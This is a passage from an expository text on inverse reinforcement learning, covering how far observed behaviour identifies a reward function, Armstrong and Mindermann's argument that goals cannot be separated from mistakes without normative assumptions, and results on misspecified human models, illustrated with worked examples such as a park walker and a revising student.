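A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. If she became less patient, with γ = 0.5, the left path would still be worth 1 to her, but its value under the shaped rewards would be −4 + 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, because the shaping terms cancel only at the γ used to construct them.

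Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves. For a planner who follows the soft Bellman equations, rearranging those equations gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy π but not the values V. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of V, there is a reward function that produces the observed policy and has V as its values. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one number per state free.

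The simplest solution sets V to zero everywhere, so the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, divided by β. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It fits any behaviour perfectly, because it treats the person as simply liking an action more the more often they take it.

### Rewards that depend on what happens next

A reward can also depend on the state an action leads to. Suppose a commuter's bus is on time on 80 per cent of days and late on the rest, and taking it is worth 6 to her on average. She might value a punctual journey at 7 and a late one at 2, or both at 6, or a punctual one at 5 and a late one at 10, perhaps because being late lets her miss a meeting. Her Q-values depend only on the average, so she behaves the same way in all three cases.

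If the bus starts running late half the time, the averages become 4.5, 6 and 7.5. If walking is worth 5 to her, a perfect planner would now walk in the first case and keep taking the bus in the other two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term S′-redistribution for changes that move reward between possible next states s′ while keeping its average the same. The reward for next states that never occur can be any number.

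The observer's prediction in the park failed for the same reason. If the observer had given the left path a separate reward for each gate it might lead to, the shaped reward for reaching gate R that way would have been 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the prediction would have been correct. But she had never reached gate R by the left path, so her behaviour gave no evidence about that reward.

Even a small change in the environment can cause a wrong prediction. Suppose the shaped rewards are 1 − k for the left path and k for leaving by gate L. If the left path now leads to gate R just 1 per cent of the time, going left has an expected total of 1 − 0.01k, which is negative for any k above 100. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.99 has the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for the standard planners. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, according to how much someone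 could lose by following one instead of the other. Among the reward functions that fit any given behaviour, there are always two whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, however small the change in the transitions. The same holds for a change in γ, as long as actions make some difference to what happens next.

This is a worst-case result. With k = 200, the woman would have to hate the path and love the gate to almost the same enormous degree. A prior that favours rewards near zero would make this very improbable, but that conclusion comes from the prior alone, because her behaviour is equally likely either way.

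### What different kinds of data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) classify data by which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same. They classify uses of the reward function by which changes would leave the result the same. The data are good enough for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

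Skalse and Abate apply this to the standard planners. The table shows what an observer can conclude from unlimited data, if the environment stays the same.

| What the observer learns | Which policies are best | How all policies rank |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities of a softmax planner | Determined | Determined |
| Every best action in each state | Determined | Not determined |
| Only one best action in each state | Not determined | Not determined |

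The softmax row holds for both hard and soft Q-values, and the only remaining ambiguities are shaping and redistribution. A perfect planner's behaviour reveals less, just as the film viewer who settled on thrillers never showed how she ranked anything else. If the observer sees only one best action in each state, even a reward of zero everywhere fits the behaviour.

If two reward functions give the same Q-values, anything computed from those Q-values will also be the same for both. Q-values average over next states, so they don't change when reward is redistributed among next states in a way that keeps the expected reward the same. This redistribution therefore can't be detected from choices in one environment, whichever rule turns the Q-values into choices.

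Asking a commuter to compare completed journeys can reveal preferences that her choice of transport could not, such as a preference for the late journeys over the punctual ones. However, comparisons can't detect shaping if the journeys start in the same place and run to the end, because shaping changes both total rewards by the same amount. If her answers never vary, they also give only a ranking, which isn't enough to tell whether she would risk her worst journey for a chance of her best. Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining sources of information can remove some of the ambiguity.

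### What makes the reward function unique

An observer can supply the missing number for each state by assuming the reward for one action there, which economists call an anchor action. If a_s is the anchor in state s, its Q-value equation becomes

V(s) = r(s, a_s) + γE[V(s′)] − (1/β) log π(a_s|s),

where the average is over the states that a_s can lead to. V is the only unknown, and there is one linear equation per state, so the observer can solve for V and then calculate every other reward.

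In the park example, suppose the observer assumes that the right path and both gates are worth 0. The observer then infers from the odds of her going left that the left path has a reward of 1. If the observer wrongly assumes that leaving by gate L is worth 5, the same calculation gives the left path a reward of −4. Both answers fit her behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect the wrong assumption from her behaviour alone.

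Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe research by Lee and colleagues on people who read fiction in instalments, where the anchor is giving up on the story. A reader who gives up plausibly gets nothing more from the story, now or later. Another option is to assume that some known mixture of actions has an average reward of zero in every state.

A different approach is to assume that rewards depend only on states. Two actions in the same state can then differ only in where they lead, so

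(1/β) log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = γ(E[V(s′) after a] − E[V(s′) after b]).

Each pair of actions therefore gives the difference in value between the places they lead to. Cao and colleagues show that when the result of each action is certain and these differences link all the states, they determine the rewards up to a constant. In the house with a bedroom, hall and kitchen, the resident can stay in the bedroom or go to the hall, and from the hall he can go to the bedroom or the kitchen, so the differences link all three rooms. If he were a softmax planner, his choices would reveal his rewards for the rooms, up to a constant.

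A person's choices may not let us compare every option with every other. If a traveller spends every day at a café or a library and every night at a hotel or a hostel, her choices reveal which daytime place and which night-time place she prefers, but not whether she likes her days more than her nights.

Assuming that rewards depend only on states rules out the possibility that an action itself is pleasant or tiring. In the park, an observer who assumed this would have to attribute the woman's preference for the left path to gate L. After the council reroutes the path, the observer would expect her to go left half the time, but she still does so 73 per cent of the time. Unlike a bad anchor, this assumption can sometimes conflict with the data. There are usually more equations than unknown values, and if no values satisfy them all, rewards must depend on actions too.

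An observer who watches the same person in two environments does not need to make assumptions about particular rewards. If the woman still goes left 73 per cent of the time after the council reroutes the path, the observer can reject the shaped reward function, which predicted 2 per cent. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward function up to a constant if their transitions or discount factors differ enough. The formula for r must give the same rewards in both environments. This gives one equation for every state and action, but only two unknown values per state. The method fails when a shaping that changes the rewards in one environment also counts as a shaping in the other, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

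Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given one policy with γ = 0.95, a program found reward functions that reproduced the policy almost exactly, but they were wrong and varied with the program's starting point. When the researchers added the policy for γ = 0.25, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. The program was given the exact policies. If the policies were estimated from real choices, small errors in the choice frequencies could produce large errors in the rewards when the two environments barely differ.

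The two sets of behaviour can also come from different people, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that experts who look different distances ahead can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. Suppose the woman in the park has an impatient friend, with γ = 0.5, who also goes left 73 per cent of the time. The shaped rewards predict 18 per cent for the friend, so they can't be right for both. This reasoning only works if the two friends want the same things, but people who differ in patience may well differ in other ways.

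A single person with a deadline can provide similar evidence, because the future gets shorter as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that this evidence can determine the reward function up to a constant if the function doesn't change over time and the observer knows the reward at the end. If a softmax resident starts in the bedroom, three moves before the deadline are enough to work out his rewards in the house. The observer must see the same countdown many times to learn how the resident's choice probabilities change from move to move.

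### Questions that don't need a unique answer

An observer can answer a question without knowing the true reward function if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues which found that some counterfactual questions, about what would happen if circumstances were different, can be answered this way. For a softmax planner, an observer can use the shaping formula to work out which ones.

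The true and shaped rewards still predict the same behaviour after a known charge is added to an action, because the charge changes both by the same amount. If the left path had a toll that cost the woman 2, its total would be −1 under either reward function, and both would predict that she goes left 27 per cent of the time. A tax that changes only the price of a car is a similar case, if the observer knows how much the money matters to the buyer.

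Predictions also stay correct when an option is removed, because the rewards for the remaining actions still differ only by shaping. Even the trivial reward function correctly predicts how a softmax planner will get to the post office when roadworks close the main street. An observer can also work out how much better one policy is than another from the same starting point, since shaping changes both total rewards by the same amount. But the observer can't compare different starting points, such as whether she is better off starting at the café or at the library.

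Questions about new consequences are riskier, as the rerouted path shows, but rough knowledge of the rewards can be enough to answer them approximately. Suppose the observer is confident that the values she places on leaving by the two gates differ by at most 0.5. The left path must then be better than the right one by between 0.5 and 1.5, so after the rerouting she will go left between 62 and 82 per cent of the time. Evidence from several environments can also help. Rawat and Rust report that predictions can carry over to a new environment when the transition matrices of the observed ones are linearly independent, even if the reward function is still not unique.

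Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also work with the whole set of possible reward functions. They assume that each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most a stated amount, ε, and keep every reward function that satisfies all these limits. They don't assume a particular planner. They require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that ε has a fixed scale.

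Suppose one cyclist always takes route A and another always takes route B, each earning a reward within ε = 0.1 of the best available, while nobody takes route C. The rewards for A and B must then be within 0.1 of each other, and C can be at most 0.1 better than the worse of the two. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible reward functions. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's ε is smaller than the share of their time they spend on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs the others have tried. For example, if the others have tried 20 pairs and the new demonstrator spends 30 per cent of their time on new ones, the set shrinks for any ε below 0.015.

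Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the truly optimal behaviour and the demonstrators' limits are tight, that behaviour is nearly optimal under every remaining reward function. This can hold even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator falls about as far short as their limit allows under a correct one and would exceed that limit under the wrong one. They also construct cases where a maximum entropy method and a ranking method keep making a substantial error, however small the guaranteed error of Kim and colleagues' method becomes.

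At best, though, this lets the observer learn as much as they could from watching a perfect planner. Equal rewards for all three routes would still fit the cyclists' behaviour, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to choose a useful reward function from the set. The limits also have to be correct, because the method may discard the true reward function if someone underestimates how far a demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour.

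## Telling goals apart from mistakes

A man plays draughts with his six-year-old granddaughter and loses. He may have wanted to win and played badly, or he may have wanted her to win and lost on purpose. Every move fits both explanations. The ambiguities in the previous section remain even when an observer knows exactly how a person plans. An observer who doesn't know how the person plans must also decide which parts of the behaviour show what the person wants and which are mistakes.

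In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued that behaviour alone can never tell a person's goals apart from their mistakes. They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. The pair is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward function into that policy. To set aside the problem of limited data, they suppose that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict what the person would do in any situation.

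### Any reward function fits any behaviour

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) starts from a simple theorem. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function is.

The resident of the house with a bedroom, a hall and a kitchen always heads for the kitchen and stays there. At least five pairs are compatible with his policy.

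| Planner | Reward function | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the actions with the highest total reward | 1 in the kitchen, 0 elsewhere | An easier way to the kitchen |
| Indifferent: heads for the kitchen whatever he wants | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Nothing, as he already does what he likes |
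| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Stopping him from doing anything he does now |
| Picks the actions with the lowest total reward | −1 in the kitchen, 0 elsewhere | A lock on the kitchen door |

All five predict his behaviour perfectly, but they imply different ways to help him. Watching him in other houses wouldn't narrow the list, because an observer could build indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs from the longer record in the same way. This problem is therefore worse than potential shaping, which an observer can often resolve by watching the same person in a second environment. Armstrong and Mindermann see it as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is the case never imply, on their own, what ought to be.

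An assistant who can't rule out any reward function may do a great deal of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy, and apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

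In words, some reward function gives the assistant at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. To see why, let M be that largest regret, and let R be a reward function under which the best and worst policies are M apart. The assistant's policy lies between them, so it is either at least M/2 below the best or at least M/2 above the worst. In the second case, reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, and the assistant falls short of it by at least M/2.

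Suppose a driver can take a passenger to the station or to the post office, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to the passenger. A driver who always goes to the station could cause a regret of 2, the largest possible, because the passenger may value the station at −1 and the post office at 1. A driver who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, half the maximum, and no other rule guarantees less.

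### Why simplicity does not help

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, kept an observer from explaining a drunk man's walk as a planned tour of paving stones. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether it could also pick out the right planner and reward function. They measured an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has five steps:

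1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can write the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs with very little extra code. The greedy planner, for example, only has to compare immediate rewards, and its reward function only has to check whether an action is the one the policy would pick.
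3. These three pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner seek the worst instead of the best also takes very little code. Every pair therefore has a mirror image that is about as simple but has the opposite wants.
5. The reasonable pair, which agrees with human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is probably more complex than those in step 3.

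The first four steps are close to proofs, but the fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence of how much detail the reasonable pair would need. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner would have to include the strength of this effect in each case and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

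People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between certain lotteries was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who divides a policy into wants and mistakes therefore adds information from their own culture and history, not from the policy.

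The fifth step could be wrong. If people choose by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might contain both. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the policy. But it would only tie with the greedy and indifferent pairs, because the first four steps would still hold.

The argument also depends on the programming language. A program's length in one language differs from its length in another by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the program for the reasonable pair is just "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which the operations used in the argument are short. This restriction is fair because nobody could design a language around the right answer without already knowing it.

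Even in ordinary languages, though, small differences in length might matter more than the argument implies. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. A simplicity prior could then strongly favour the reasonable pair over its mirror image, but it could just as easily favour the mirror image, depending on details unrelated to the person, such as whether the language has a shorter way to write "maximum" or "minimum".

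Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of complexity. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only the complexity of the reward function favours the one that is zero everywhere, and penalising only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three simple pairs. However, an observer could still divide the possible situations into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

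### What could supply the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The need for them is clear from Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a policy under a reward function is an average over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summing over planners p,

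and the observer can't calculate it without a prior P(p) over planners.

Inverse planning and IRL already use assumptions of this kind. The softmax rule makes better actions more probable, which excludes a planner that seeks the worst actions. Shah and colleagues' programs learned the planner from data, but they relied either on tasks with known rewards or on starting from a nearly perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that no amount of behaviour could replace such assumptions.

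Psychology could supply some of the assumptions needed to tell goals apart from mistakes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues recommend resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The theory suggests which mistakes to expect, and it gives more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. It also makes the anti-greedy planner implausible, because someone who had compared their options would be unlikely to pick the worst.

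Resource rationality doesn't exclude the greedy pair, though, because someone who is rewarded for exactly what they do needs almost no thought to act perfectly. To exclude this pair, the observer must also expect people's rewards to depend on a few general things, such as being in the kitchen, rather than being set separately for every action.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that resource rationality would solve the problem. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and they rejected its assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker against a prior that only describes how people plan and leaves open what they want. But even this prior is a normative assumption, because it treats people as broadly sensible in pursuing what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it lets us understand people as rational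 while allowing for their mistakes.

People often agree about one another's mistakes. Most families watching the game of draughts, for example, would agree that the grandfather lost on purpose. Because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people who agree must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour. One may be the expectation that agents act efficiently, which infants already have at nine months. A machine could learn such assumptions from people's judgements about what counts as a mistake, though it would also have to deal with their disagreements.

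Evidence from inside a person's head might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only four tens would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She has to call or fold, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he probably has the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and both fit her choice.

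If we could read the program that Alice runs, we might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would go beyond what *Learning human preferences* calls "black-box" knowledge, which is knowledge of how an agent behaves in every circumstance. But we would first have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. Deciding which brain activity is a want and which is a belief may need normative assumptions as well.

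Asking Alice about her motives doesn't fully solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour, which an observer can interpret only by assuming something about when and why she tells the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### What a nearly right planner costs

Even with good normative assumptions, an observer won't have exactly the right planner. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is therefore how wrong the planner can be before the inferred reward function is also wrong.

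Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this question for the three standard planners, assuming unlimited data. They used two tests of success. The easier test requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the harder test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Planner the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
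|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None |
| Softmax with hard Q-values | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong β |

An observer who assumes perfect planning treats everything a person does as one of the best options, so a single kind of regular mistake is enough to mislead it. The softmax rule tolerates mistakes much better, but regular ones can still mislead an observer who uses it. Suppose a traveller likes the bus best, then the train, then a taxi. He takes the bus on 60 per cent of trips, but he often forgets about the train, so he takes a taxi on 30 per cent and the train on only 10 per cent. With β = 1, the observer correctly infers that he likes the bus best, but wrongly infers that he values a taxi ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more than the train. If the buses stopped running and the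 observer had to choose for him, it would pick a taxi even though he would prefer the train.

This tolerance covers random errors of almost any form, but it doesn't cover many of the systematic errors that psychologists study. It requires the person to take the best action more often than any other action in every state. A man who smokes every day but would be better off not smoking doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the naive planner who keeps giving in at the door of the doughnut shop.

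None of the three planners tolerates a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even nearly correct values don't always give a similar reward function, though Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that they would. The 2024 paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they have almost nothing to do with each other. However small the error in γ or in the transition probabilities, there are true reward functions for which the inferred one can be about 0.5 away.

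Such errors arise when large costs and benefits nearly cancel. Suppose a student can spend a dull week revising, at a cost of 100, for a benefit of 101.5 that arrives one step later. Her discount factor is 0.99, so revising is worth

−100 + 0.99 × 101.5 = 0.485

to her. With β = 1, she revises 62 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the cost but assumes γ = 1 infers from this that the benefit is 100.485. If an adviser then uses the inferred benefit with her real discount factor, revising appears to be worth

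−100 + 0.99 × 100.485 ≈ −0.52,

and the adviser will tell her not to bother. An adviser who kept γ = 1 would give the right advice here, because the two errors cancel. But if the benefit took two steps to arrive, revising would really be worth −0.52 to her, and this adviser would still recommend it.

Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 in γ is small compared with the uncertainty about its value. An error in β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

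Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any planner whose output varies smoothly with the rewards, a tiny change in a person's observed behaviour can lead an observer to infer a nearly opposite reward function. Suppose another traveller hardly minds hills, and the flat road is worth only 0.004 more to him than the hilly one. With β = 1, he takes the flat road 50.1 per cent of the time. If the observer's record shows 49.9 per cent, the observer infers the opposite preference. The distance between reward functions ignores their scale, so this counts as a very serious error even though the choice hardly matters to him.

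All of these results concern the worst case, and they don't hold for every reward function. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer who knows which reward functions are likely could look for guarantees that cover only those. But Armstrong and Mindermann count such knowledge as a normative assumption.

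### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured the error in the planner by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted action probabilities match the real ones and grows as they move further apart. They measured the error in the reward function by the squared distance between its inferred and true parameters.

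Suppose a thermostat can take any setting from 0 to 10, and an observer who sees someone set it to 7 infers that they like warm rooms. Now suppose that people who like cold rooms behave as the observer expects, except that they are strangely drawn to settings very close to 7. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the observer's planner is almost right. But a setting of 7 is now much better evidence of liking the cold. Hong and colleagues prove that an example like this exists for any set of observations when actions vary continuously. They think it is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions the observer happens to see.

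They then proved that such cases can't arise under a condition called strong log-concavity:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The averages are over the observations the person might produce and the states they visit. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities of actions curve as θ changes. Roughly, the condition means that as a reward keeps rising, an action can't become less attractive and then more attractive. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but many natural biases seem to satisfy it.

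For a person who discounts at γ* when the observer assumes γ̃, they also show that

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

The bound shrinks to zero as the observer's estimate improves, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 7.3. An observer who assumed the person chose completely at random would have a divergence of at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In this example, the bound is informative only if the two discount factors are within about 0.002 of each other.

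The experiments are better evidence that moderate errors in the assumed planner are often harmless. Hong and colleagues simulated agents in small grids that underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too little weight to future rewards. They also simulated Lunar Lander agents that misjudged how their engines worked or hadn't finished learning. In each case, small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred reward.

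They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people, then mixed its behaviour with that of a near-perfect pilot to make a series of increasingly accurate models. The more accurate models gave better estimates of where the people were trying to land.

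In all of these tasks, the unknown part of the reward function was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there was little scope for large rewards to cancel out in the way they did for the student. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one reward function, which they say is rarely true. They add that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. They also reject the squared distance, because two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

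The student's case shows that how serious an error seems depends on how it is measured. The observer's estimate of the benefit was wrong by only 1 per cent. That is accurate enough to show roughly how much she values good marks, but the error was large enough to reverse an adviser's recommendation about whether she should revise.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

Random mistakes can show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, as the film viewer's occasional choice of a comedy did. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) showed that systematic mistakes can be informative in the same way.

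Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, who might care a little or a lot about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars in every case. One who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front, but only if she cared a lot about speed. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and started with four equally likely reward functions. Its log loss for the true one (lower is better) therefore started at ln 4 ≈ 1.39. After watching the driver, its log loss averaged 0.69 when she planned three steps ahead, 0.82 for five steps and 1.38 for seven, so it learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead.

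Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight revealed more about the reward function than perfect planning did, at least at some strengths of the bias. The exception was a bias in which people feel gains and losses less than in proportion to their size and may weigh losses more heavily than gains. Optimism about chance events was the most informative.

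These advantages depend on the observer knowing the bias. An observer that assumed the softmax rule for agents with other biases could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, because an observer that assumes the wrong planner can become confident in the wrong answer. A prior that treats three goals as equally likely has a log loss of 1.1. When the walker took an absent-minded step, one observer ended up giving the true goal a probability of 0.002, which is a log loss of 6.2.

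Observers who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually still did better than those who used the softmax rule. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited number of steps, did less harm than assuming random errors. These results support Hong and colleagues' view that improving the planner is worthwhile. But the simulated agents had known biases and rewards, so the experiments don't show how an observer would discover a real person's bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone wouldn't be enough to identify it.

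Researchers could also change the behaviour to suit the model. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task to a robot, because this could make their preferences clearer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested in human studies whether researchers can bring people's expressed preferences closer to the model an algorithm assumes. Such changes could make inference more accurate in a training session, but they don't help an observer interpret what people do elsewhere.

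### Is an inferred reward what a person values?

An observer of the man who smokes every day but wishes to quit could conclude that he plans well and enjoys smoking more than he minds the risk, or that he values his health but keeps giving in to craving. Both explanations can fit everything he does, including throwing away half-full packets and telling his friends that he wants to stop. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices would accept the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach acceptable in many cases but warn against taking it too far, because failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that someone wanted to fail.

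Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a related case, in which someone drugs or manipulates a person, which changes what the person pursues. One pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour has a planner that always works and a reward function that changes with the drug. Another has a reward function that stays the same and a planner that stops serving it once the drug takes effect. Under the second pair, the drug leads to high regret, and they say that it overrides the person's reward function. For the smoker, this would mean that nicotine changed how he acts without changing what he values.

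But the same description fits someone who learns to love opera. She avoids it at first, but after attending a few performances she spends half her salary on tickets. An observer could say that opera overrode her reward function, though most people would say that her tastes had developed. The observer couldn't tell from the two records of behaviour alone which change was an addiction and which was a developed taste.

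Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition has no natural baseline, so failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their reward function. The definition also leaves out self-determination. If we assume the smoker values only his health, altering his brain so that he never smokes again would reduce his regret, even if it were done without his consent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether a reward function can represent what people value. They note that researchers use "reward" to mean several things, including how desirable something is in itself, how useful it is for getting something else, and a brain signal that promotes learning. A cigarette could produce a strong learning signal in a man who sees nothing desirable about smoking. An observer who infers a single reward value for smoking can't tell which of these it measures.

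A reward function also depends only on the present state and action, so it can't easily represent the importance of keeping a promise. If the smoker promised his daughter last year that he would quit, the state has to include that promise before the reward function can penalize him for breaking it. Researchers can add such facts to the state, but they first have to know which parts of the past matter to him.

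A deeper difficulty is that a reward function puts everything on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but here it might make no difference. If people in this position chose each country half the time, an observer using the softmax rule would infer that the two were worth the same to them. Experiments have found such gaps in people's preferences, so a single scale is at best an approximation.

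More flexible alternatives include a list of separate rewards for freedom and security, or a number for each complete history instead of each state, but this flexibility makes inference harder. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more. With numbers for complete histories, an observer could also suppose that she values only this exact sequence of purchases. That explanation fits just as well, but it is as uninformative as the greedy pair.

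Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons. In their three-stage model of choice, a person evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as health or honesty, then weighs these evaluations against one another where possible, and finally decides. Applying the concepts can take a good deal of thought. For instance, judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. An observer could in principle invert this model too, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They suggest using language models to supply approximate meanings for the concepts, since language models have learned from how people use the words.

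*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises treating preferences as a substitute for values. It adds that current methods of training language models on people's preferences treat both the preferences and the values behind them as uniform and unchanging.

Knowing a person's reasons can also improve predictions, as with the traveller who took the flat road because it passed a bakery. If a man smokes at work mainly because his friends meet at the smokers' corner, he may well stop within a month after they quit.

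## Using inferred goals to predict and imitate people

Predicting or imitating a person may not require knowing what they want. In behavioural cloning, a program learns a policy directly from records of states and actions, much as other programs learn to label photographs. This method needs no planner or reward function and doesn't have to separate what the person wants from their mistakes, so it avoids most of the problems of inferring goals.

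The usual argument for inferring a reward function is that it should still apply in situations where no behaviour has been observed, such as on an unfamiliar road or after a change in the law. Rawat and Rust also quote Ng and Russell's view that a reward function often describes behaviour far more briefly than a policy does. If so, an observer should be able to learn it from less data.

### How copying errors build up

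In 1988, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to drive a van by showing it how people drove. Good drivers rarely stray from their path, so the network had almost no examples of how to get back to it. A small steering error could therefore put the van in a situation the network hadn't been trained on, where it was likely to make another error.

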